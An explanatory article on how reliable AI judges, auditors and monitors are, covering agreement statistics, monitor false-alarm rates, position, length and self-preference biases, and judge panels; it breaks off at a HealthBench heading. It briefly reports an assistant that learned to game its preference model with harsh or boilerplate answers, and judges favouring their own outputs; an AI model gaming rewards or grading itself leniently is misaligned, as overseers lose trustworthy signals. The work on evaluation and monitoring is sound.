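# AI feedback beyond training: how reliable it is for evaluation, monitoring and improvement

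## What AI feedback is and how its reliability is measured

AI feedback is a score, label, comparison or written critique that an AI system gives on an AI system's behaviour, in a role a person could have filled. Developers first used it to train chatbots, because it cost far less than paying people to compare answers. They now also use it to grade models before release, monitor them in use and choose between versions of a product. In most of these newer uses, a person or a piece of software acts on the verdict instead of training a model on it, for example by approving a release, sending a conversation to a reviewer or blocking an answer. A wrong verdict then does harm directly, and measuring how often verdicts are wrong takes more than counting how often the AI and a person agree.

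### Origins in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for turning a language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to write answers that the preference model scores highly. This typically takes tens of thousands of human comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic kept this method but had an AI model, instead of people, make the comparisons about harm. Apart from some worked examples, the only human input on harm was 16 written principles, which the researchers acknowledged choosing in a fairly ad hoc way.

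Training began with self-correction. A model answered a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour, criticised its own answer using a principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained a model on the rewrites. That model then wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, both answers and a randomly drawn principle, such as a request to choose what a wise and polite person would be more likely to say, and had to choose between the answers. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, so the data showed how close each choice was. They gathered 182,831 comparisons, added 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture and used it to reward the assistant. They called the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

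Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than ones trained on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. With too much training, however, the assistant learned to get high scores from the preference model by being overly harsh or by answering most hostile prompts with boilerplate about the user being "valid, valued, and cared for".

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared AI labels directly with human labels, which Bai and colleagues had not done. Human raters preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to those of a baseline 71% of the time, and summaries from a model trained on human labels 73% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback model. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less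 than a tenth as much as human labels. The AI labels also showed position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, their largest labelling model chose the same position again in 18% of pairs and their smallest in 56%. To counter this, they asked in both orders and averaged the results.

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as relying on $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ given the prompt $x$. RLAIF replaces this with $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the corresponding probability for an AI. This raises the questions of how closely the AI's preferences match people's and how the mismatch affects whatever the feedback is used for. Both questions apply even when the feedback isn't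 used for training.

### The same verdict without training

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the set-up built for cheap preference data also made large-scale evaluation possible. For example, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that writes short messages telling members why a title might suit them. A language model checks each message against written criteria. If a message fails, the system sends the checker's stated reason back to the writing model, which tries again up to three times. If the message still fails, the system drops it. Over a five-week experiment, the system handled hundreds of thousands of messages a week and passed more than 75% of them. It used the checker's verdicts to block drafts and guide rewrites, but never to change the writing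 model's weights.

The checker at Netflix is a *judge*, a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a *rubric*. An *auditor* is an AI agent that creates test situations and converses with a model to bring out a behaviour. A *monitor* reads the activity of a model in use and flags what needs attention. These roles are easy to combine. In Petri, an open-source toolbox that Anthropic launched in October 2025, an auditor starts from a short written instruction, plays out a scenario with the model under test, and passes the transcript to a judge for scoring.

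Before release, auditors and judges inform a decision about a whole model, and people usually have time to read the transcripts behind a bad score. Once the model is in use, a verdict concerns one message or session and is often needed immediately. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a system in which a judge scores live answers and, if the score falls below a set threshold, the model is suspended until someone has diagnosed the problem. When developers revise a system, a judge compares the old version with a candidate, and the result helps them decide which to keep. Errors at this stage can accumulate because the next revision starts from the version they kept.

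### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and *validity* is whether it captures what it is meant to capture. A judge that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly reliable, because it returns the same verdict every time it sees the same pair in the same order. But it has no validity, because its verdict has nothing to do with the answers. It would still score 100% on a test set that always listed the better answer first. Swapping the order exposes the flaw, because the judge then picks the other answer.

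Real judges show milder forms of the same fault. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that one small model, Qwen 3 8B, agreed with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs (0.992, where the maximum is 1), but its share of verdicts for the first position was 19 percentage points away from a fair judge's even split.

Measurement theory, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) borrows from psychology and the social sciences, distinguishes random from systematic error. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not systematic error, and much of the error in AI judges seems to be systematic. Taking a majority vote helps little when a judge keeps making the same mistake. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled a very small judge once, three times and five times on deliberately tricky comparisons,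 and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 0.463 to 0.475 to 0.482.

A judge can also keep its verdict under every irrelevant change and still miss the relevant ones. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this by editing scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the wording or tone. Others changed how far the claim went beyond its evidence, for example by turning a method that may help in one river basin into one that helps in all basins. Human annotators decided whether an edit had that effect. Seven judges, compared at settings that made them similarly steady, kept their verdict on 94.5% of the cosmetic edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Most published tests of judges check only for unwanted changes in verdict, so these judges would score well on them.

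Some reliability statistics describe the answers being judged rather than the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had a model check 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The low value therefore does not show that the judge is poor, since a judge that never erred would score about the same. The coefficient mostly reflects how much the answers differ from one another. To learn about the judge itself, an evaluator must either vary the judge's instructions or compare its verdicts with *reference labels*, which are human verdicts or checked facts used to test an AI verdict.

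### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest comparison with reference labels is the share of cases on which judge and person agree. Two raters who labelled at random would also agree some of the time, however, and *Cohen's kappa* subtracts that part:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

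Suppose a judge and a person each label 200 answers as acceptable or bad, and agree on 170 (85%). If both use the two labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If they still agree on 85% but both call 90% of the answers acceptable, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

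Kappa drops with the 90/10 split because the raters rarely agree on which answers are bad. Each rater marks 20 answers as bad, but they pick the same answer only 5 times. Their other 165 agreements are on answers that both found acceptable. The judge missed 15 of the 20 bad answers that the person found, which matters if its purpose was to find them. A judge that called every answer acceptable would reach 90% agreement and a kappa of zero.

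In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI models, the judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.71. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 54%, which a reader could not calculate from the percentage alone. The labels were therefore nearly balanced, and the percentage overstated the judge's reliability only slightly.

Kappa depends on the mix of labels, so kappas from two test sets with different mixes are not directly comparable. It also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Zhu's judge was wrong on 4.7% of checklist points overall, and nearly all of its errors were too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so anyone who used its scores to decide which answers pass would pass too many.

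Where a judge gives scores instead of labels, evaluators often report *rank correlation*, which measures whether judge and people put the answers in the same order. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $d$ is the difference between an answer's two ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. If a judge swaps the top two of five answers and gets the rest right, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The measure suits a developer who wants to know which of several models is best. It is a poor guide to whether any of them is good enough, because a judge that added two points to every score would still get a perfect 1. Ordinary correlation shares the weakness: Zhu's judge correlated with the correct totals at 0.92 and still credited answers with almost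 half a point too much on average.

### Searching for rare failures

Monitors look for something uncommon, so three other measures are more useful for them. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. A related measure, the false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. People easily confuse it with the share of flagged cases that are harmless, which can be very different.

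If 100 of a million sessions are bad, a monitor with 90% recall catches 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would look excellent in most test reports, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions.

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

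At a 1% false-positive rate, a reviewer would read more than a hundred flagged sessions for each bad one. At 0.01%, nearly half of the alarms are real. The monitor misses ten bad sessions in both the top and bottom rows. Overall accuracy is useless here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.

This problem usually doesn't show up in test sets, because their builders include plenty of bad cases to have something to measure. On 1,000 sessions of which half are bad, the same monitor, with its 1% false-alarm rate, raises 450 real alarms and 5 false ones, for a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94. On the million live sessions, its F1 is about 0.02. Kong and colleagues deliberately included many failures, about 54% of their roughly 900 test messages, and they warn that their results measure agreement on that set, not the rate of defects that members see.

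To reasonably claim that a monitor's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.01%, evaluators would need to run it on about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. After only 1,000 such sessions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate only about 3% of the alarms in the example would be real.

### When people disagree with each other

All of these measures treat the reference label as correct, but human labels are often wrong, which limits what agreement with people can show. Suppose each person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two people will then agree on 74.5% of questions. A judge that is always right will agree with any one person only 85% of the time and will appear to be wrong on the other 15%. If the reference label is instead the majority answer of three people, it will be right about 94% of the time,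 so a perfect judge will still score only about 94%.

This limit varies widely between studies. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 answers and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average, so a large gap between the judge's scores and theirs would most likely come from the judge. Agreement was much lower in *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), where a judge decided whether a model had held its position or given way when challenged. Two people who labelled the same 30 cases had a kappa of only 0.395 with each other, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes most of the error to cases near the boundary between the labels. That may well be right, but with only 30 cases and such noisy labels, a judge with a systematic fault could have produced similar numbers.

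Yang and colleagues found both situations in a single study. On one set of comparisons, their best judge reached a kappa of 0.753 with the human labels, against 0.920 for people, so there is room for improvement. On another set, it reached 0.620, against 0.562 for people. Once a judge scores above the human figure, these labels can no longer be used to distinguish better judges from worse ones, so the higher score does not show that the judge is better than people. The same caution applies to Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels matched human preferences on summaries 78% of the time, where people match each other 73–77% of the time. That comparison may also favour the AI slightly, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, and took the human figure from earlier work.

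A judge can also match human labels for the wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features of an answer, and these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels across five public reference sets. A judge that favours the same features would agree with the labels partly for that reason. Where human raters tend to prefer longer answers, a judge that shares this preference could even score higher than one that ignores length.

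Kong and colleagues base the passing score for an AI judge on how much human raters disagree. Each week, at least three people rate about 300 messages, and the majority rating becomes the reference label. The judge passes if it scores no lower than two standard deviations below the average rater. This avoids penalizing the judge for cases that people also find hard, but it lowers the passing score in weeks when raters disagree most, so passing then is weaker evidence. The judge passed in all five weeks of the trial.

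Before relying on any AI verdict, one needs to know what the AI is judging, which reference label researchers tested it against, how often and in which direction it errs, and what follows from a mistake. The consequences of a mistake depend on how the verdict is used. At Netflix, a bad message that the judge passes reaches members, while a good one that it rejects leads to a rewrite or, at worst, a missing message. Kong and colleagues therefore gave catching bad messages three times the weight of passing good ones when they tuned the judge. The same weighting could be a poor choice where a low score takes a working model out of service.

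## Judges that compare chatbot answers

Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is the most thoroughly studied task for an AI judge. Developers use these choices to rank models and check whether a new version improves on the old one. The usual evidence that AI judges can do this is that they agree with people about 85% of the time, but that figure excludes ties and comes from votes on which people often disagreed with each other.

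### How AI judges became common

In 2023 most standard tests of language models used questions with short, checkable answers, and they barely distinguished the chatbots that people liked from the raw models they were built on. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two alternatives. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

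The researchers then asked language models to do the voting. They gave the judge a question and two answers, and told it to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge had to explain its comparison before it output A, B or C, where C meant a tie. They also told it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.

To check the verdicts, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. On first-turn answers, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with them in 85% of the comparisons where both named a winner, while two people agreed with each other in 81%. When ties counted as a third verdict, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. The well-known finding of over 80% agreement therefore covers only about 64% of the comparisons (859 of 1,343). Agreement also rose with the gap between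 the models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Developers who compare two versions of the same product are usually at the lower end of that range.

Still, the judge was very attractive because it agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, cost far less than human judges, and gave a written explanation. Zheng and colleagues also released their questions and votes, and MT-Bench became the most widely used test of judges.

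The researchers had already found a serious weakness in how GPT-4 judged maths answers. In 20 trials on ten questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. The answers it was judging seemed to mislead it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put its solution in the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3.

### Pairs with a known right answer

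People can also prefer a wrong answer, especially if it is well written and the question is hard. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore used correctness instead of human votes to decide which answer was better. They took difficult questions with known answers, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. This gave 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, their style gave the judge little indication of which was correct.

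Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with a more elaborate one, which the researchers described as close to guessing. That description is a little harsh, because a judge that guessed at random each time would pick the correct answer in both orders only 25% of the time, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero.

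Models' ability to judge answers was closely linked to their ability to solve the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 65% of the questions correctly and judged 64% of the pairs correctly. On coding, however, it solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly, so a model that can do a task can't necessarily grade it. Reasoning before the verdict helped a lot. OpenAI's o3-mini judged 71% of the pairs correctly at its lowest reasoning setting and 81% at its highest.

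### Twenty-one judges on three tests

In the largest comparison so far, Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with human votes), JudgeBench, and RewardBench (2,981 pairs in which one response is marked as better).

The researchers tested the judges for agreement, consistency and bias. To measure agreement, they compared each judge's single verdict on each pair with the reference label. To measure consistency, they had most of the judges repeat each MT-Bench and JudgeBench verdict three to five times in both orders. To measure bias, they had all 21 judge the MT-Bench pairs in both orders and checked whether position or length predicted the verdict. The table shows nine of the judges. Exact match is the share of verdicts that agree with the label, leaving out ties, and the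 last two columns come from MT-Bench.

| Judge | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench exact match | JudgeBench kappa (rank) | Position bias | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 (1) | 0.964 | 0.841 (2) | 0.038 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 (2) | 0.956 | 0.875 (1) | 0.004 | 0.958 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.845 | 0.486 (3) | 0.791 | 0.545 (13) | 0.094 | 0.916 |
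| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 (5) | 0.664 | 0.283 (20) | 0.057 | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 (7) | 0.812 | 0.606 (9) | 0.083 | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.829 | 0.447 (10) | 0.838 | 0.603 (10) | 0.002 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 (14) | 0.804 | 0.578 (12) | 0.125 | 0.988 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 (17) | 0.868 | 0.715 (5) | 0.020 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 (18) | 0.645 | 0.289 (19) | 0.192 | 0.992 |

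A judge's rank on one test was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 12 places higher. Eleven of the 21 judges differed by at least four places between at least two of the three tests, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all of them.

Some of this movement is noise. All 21 judges had MT-Bench kappas between 0.376 and 0.511, and each kappa, based on 2,391 comparisons, has a margin of error of about ±0.03. The judges in 5th and 15th place were only 0.03 apart. On JudgeBench the kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, so the differences there are much easier to trust. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 improved clearly with each generation on JudgeBench, scoring 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606, but their MT-Bench scores barely changed, at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457.

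The tests also measure different things. Llama 3.3 70B predicts which answer people will like about as well as much newer models do, but it identifies the correct answer only 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its MT-Bench score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would check technical answers. The study may understate what the newer judges can do, because the researchers switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in most of the models that have it.

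### How much of the gap is due to chance

Norman and colleagues' main claim is that exact match greatly overstates how well judges discriminate, because it ignores agreement by chance. On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, exact match was 0.849 and kappa was 0.511.

Chance correction alone cannot produce a gap that large. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.5, and an exact match of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.70. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and the same exact match gives a kappa of 0.77.

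Ties account for much of the rest. Exact match leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, but kappa appears to include them. The researchers never state this directly, though they describe the MT-Bench labels as A, B or tie, with a chance baseline of about one third. On that basis, the agreement needed to produce the reported kappa is

$$p_o = p_e + \kappa(1-p_e) = 0.333 + 0.511 \times 0.667 = 0.674$$

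This is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. So about 17 of the 34 points come from including ties, and about 16 from correcting for chance. If ties were less common and chance agreement were 0.40, the split would be about 14 and 20. In both cases, correcting for chance accounts for only around half of the gap.

JudgeBench has no tied labels, but something similar seems to happen there. On the same 350 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher exact match than Claude Opus 4.6 but a lower kappa. With balanced labels, their kappas should have been about 0.93 and 0.91, but they were 0.841 and 0.875. The most likely explanation is that exact match also skips pairs where the judge declared a tie or gave no usable verdict, while kappa counts them as disagreements. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, such cases would need to make up only about 5% of the pairs to explain the difference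 between its expected and actual kappa.

Reporting kappa is still good advice, but a kappa of 0.511 on MT-Bench is not as bad as it looks. In the original study, two people agreed 63% of the time, which by the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.44. On follow-up questions they agreed 67% of the time, which gives about 0.50. The best judges therefore agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, which helps explain why MT-Bench separates strong judges so poorly.

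When people see a tie but the judge picks a winner, the disagreement matters if the judge's picks follow something irrelevant, such as position or length, because they then add up in favour of one model. Random picks cancel out over many questions.

### Position bias and judging both orders

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, then having each judge compare the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of the pairs, and Claude v1 for 24%. Claude v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases, despite an instruction in the prompt not to.

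Norman and colleagues measured position bias as how far the share of a judge's verdicts favoring the answer shown first was from an even split. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which was also the most repeatable judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as the least biased judge, had the second-highest bias (0.125) and was the second most repeatable.

The size of the bias is less certain than its existence. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs. If the model always picks a winner, those changes can shift the first position's share of wins by at most 9.5 points, half the reported bias. The researchers may have calculated the bias differently from how they describe it. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret and can reveal problems that the average hides. MiniMax M2.7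 had a position bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs, presumably because changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Yang and colleagues found a similar rate for the same model, 14.7%, on a different test.

Judges usually changed their verdicts more often on harder questions. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of pairs on MT-Bench and 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, doing so on only about 2% of JudgeBench pairs.

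The standard remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and declare a tie unless the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judge calls and removes the effect of position, but it adds no information about which answer is better. With GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench, it would leave 38% of the pairs undecided. Choosing the order at random for each pair requires only one call. Position can still make individual verdicts wrong, but over many questions it favors neither model.

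Answer order matters in test sets too. The standard way of loading RewardBench puts the better response first in every pair, so Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the responses. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) say in *JudgeSense* that they withdrew an earlier version of their test, partly because it always put the correct answer first.

### Length and self-preference

Judging each pair in both orders does not correct for length bias, because changing the order doesn't change the length of the answers. To test for this bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one by repeating the list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time. In a more recent test, Yang and colleagues added harmless filler to answers and measured a length bias of 0.547 for a very small model and about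 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Stronger judges are less biased toward padded answers, but some still show the bias.

Norman and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion, finding a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. This is hard to reconcile with the human votes. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of the usable MT-Bench comparisons. A judge that agrees with 85% of such votes must choose the longer answer at least 55% of the time, which would normally produce a correlation well above 0.01. The two studies did not use exactly the same comparisons, but the near-zero correlations may be due more to how they were calculated than to how the judges behaved.

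A correlation with length isn't necessarily a bias, since longer answers are sometimes better. Padding tests avoid this problem by adding length without adding content. The votes can't be used to tell whether the correlation is a bias, because MT-Bench is one of the sets whose labels Chen and colleagues could often reproduce from surface features alone (67.4% of the votes). They also found that an attempt to remove length as a clue from RewardBench had overcorrected, making the shorter response the correct one in 59.7% of pairs.

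Self-preference is harder to measure. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were limited, so Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion. A clean test would require rewriting one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

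The standard test sets are poorly suited to detecting whether a judge favours its own answers. The MT-Bench answers come from six models released in 2023 or earlier, none of which is among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges. In JudgeBench, one model wrote both answers in every pair, so favouring that model cannot affect the result. A judge can therefore do well on both test sets and still favour its own answers when its developer uses it to compare them with a competitor's.

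In JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on pairs of answers written by GPT-4o but only 45% on pairs it had written itself. Tan and colleagues had selected questions that the model writing the answers found hard, so some drop was expected. But a model asked to check its own work is in much the same position, because it often cannot recognise its own mistakes.

### Changes in wording and layout

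A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of its instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded versions of the same instruction, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated each version unchanged. The difference between a judge's agreement across the two wordings and its agreement with itself on identical prompts shows how much the wording matters beyond ordinary randomness.

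Choosing between two answers was fairly stable, with rewording the instruction lowering agreement by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 was much less stable, and agreement fell by 18.1 points. Llama 3 8B gave identical ratings when the prompt was repeated exactly but changed a third of them when it was reworded. The gap between the two tasks supports pairwise comparison, although they used different material as well as different scales. The researchers also did not have anyone independently confirm that each pair of instructions meant the same thing.

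Layout is another possible source of error. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool for testing judges, released in February 2026 at RAND, a nonprofit research institution. The tool has a language model produce altered versions of a set of answers. Adding blank lines or indentation, paraphrasing, or making the text longer or shorter with the same content should leave the score unchanged. Other alterations should reverse it. A person can review the altered answers before the judge scores them. In these tests, the judge scores one answer at a time instead of comparing two.

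The researchers tried the tool on four judges and concluded that layout changes impaired the judges more than paraphrasing did. Their figures support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over the four.

| Test set | Unaltered copies | Changed layout | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (school essays, scored 1 to 6) | 38% | 35–53% | 60% |
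| HarmBench (harmful or not) | 68% | 50–62% | 72% |
| FORTRESS (security misuse) | 83% | 73–83% | 58% |

On the essays, the judges did no better with unaltered copies than with reformatted ones, so layout was not the main problem. They did better on paraphrased essays than on the originals, but this is probably noise, since most tests used only about ten items. The HarmBench results do suggest that layout matters, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did more harm than reformatting. The tool is more useful than these first results, because a developer could run it on a few hundred of their own examples and compare every altered version with the unaltered baseline.

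### Why a panel of judges helps less than expected

If every judge has its own quirks, combining several should help. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed replacing a single judge with a panel of different models. If the judges make their mistakes independently, three that are each right 80% of the time will reach a correct majority 89.6% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested whether real judges are independent enough for this to work. They described the similarity of the judges' errors with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. In their model, each question has its own probability $q$ that a judge gets it right, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is the judge's overall accuracy. A high $\rho$ pushes $q$ towards 0 or 1, so that a question tends to be easy for the whole panel or to defeat all of it. For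 three judges that are each right 80% of the time, the model gives:

| Error correlation | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.30 | 83.6% |
| 0.68 | 80.6% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

In panels made by sampling one model several times, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. At those levels, extra votes add almost nothing. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off from the panels' real accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation were off by less than one.

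Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Models from different companies share much of their training material, and in these panels they also shared a prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an analysis by Kohli of nine leading judges from seven model families, which together provided about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula for the effective number of votes, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, also gives about two for nine judges with a correlation of 0.44. In a small test by Dev and colleagues on 32 edited records of AI agents at work, the best panel of three was right 90.6% of the time, the same as each of the two best single judges.

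Having judges debate each other does not clearly help either. Yang and colleagues paired a weak judge with a strong one, GLM-5.1. After up to three rounds of debate, the pair reached an accuracy of 0.897, which was much higher than the weak judge's but slightly below the 0.900 that GLM-5.1 scored alone. The researchers also did not log which replies their software failed to read, so they could not tell how much of the change came from the debate.

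A panel is still useful when its members disagree, because the case is probably close and worth a person's time. But a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it appears from the number of votes, and adding judges cannot correct a preference they all share, such as one for longer answers.

### When human preferences are unstable

Agreement with human votes is worth measuring only if the votes reflect real preferences. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many may not. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, gave different answers when the wording changed, or formed a view on the spot from whatever came to mind. Annotators may also understand the question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive.

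The researchers tested how much this matters on two sets of human ratings. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These annotators leaned in a particular direction, whereas random errors would have tended to cancel out. The human verdict can therefore depend heavily on whose ratings are counted. This doesn't prove that the remaining labels are better, because the people removed may also have held different views.

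The objection applies less to some comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and their figures concern harm, where values differ more than they do over a coding question. In many MT-Bench comparisons, one answer is clearly better. The objection may still apply to the close ones. When a person disagreed with GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' study, the researchers showed them its reasoning, and in 34% of cases the person was willing to change their vote. Some had surely noticed a mistake they had made, but others may not have had much of a preference to begin with.

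When a judge is validated on such votes, low agreement on close comparisons may be weak evidence of the judge's quality, and high agreement may mean that it has learned the same passing influences as the voters. To find the affected comparisons, developers can ask some annotators the same question again weeks later, with the order of the answers swapped. If people often change which answer they prefer in a group of comparisons, their votes on that group cannot show whether one judge is better than another. Repeating the question won't reveal that two people understand "helpful" differently, since each may be consistent. To detect such differences, developers have to ask a narrower question, such as which answer contains fewer errors.

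## Judges that grade medical and professional work

In tests of medical and professional work, experts often list in advance what a good answer should contain. An AI judge then checks the answer for each item instead of deciding which answer is better overall. The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025. Its grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but physicians disagree quite often.

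An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), tested an AI judge without such a checklist. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose between pairs of AI answers to 25 requests in each field. The AI judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are now mainly useful as a historical baseline.

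### How HealthBench scores an answer

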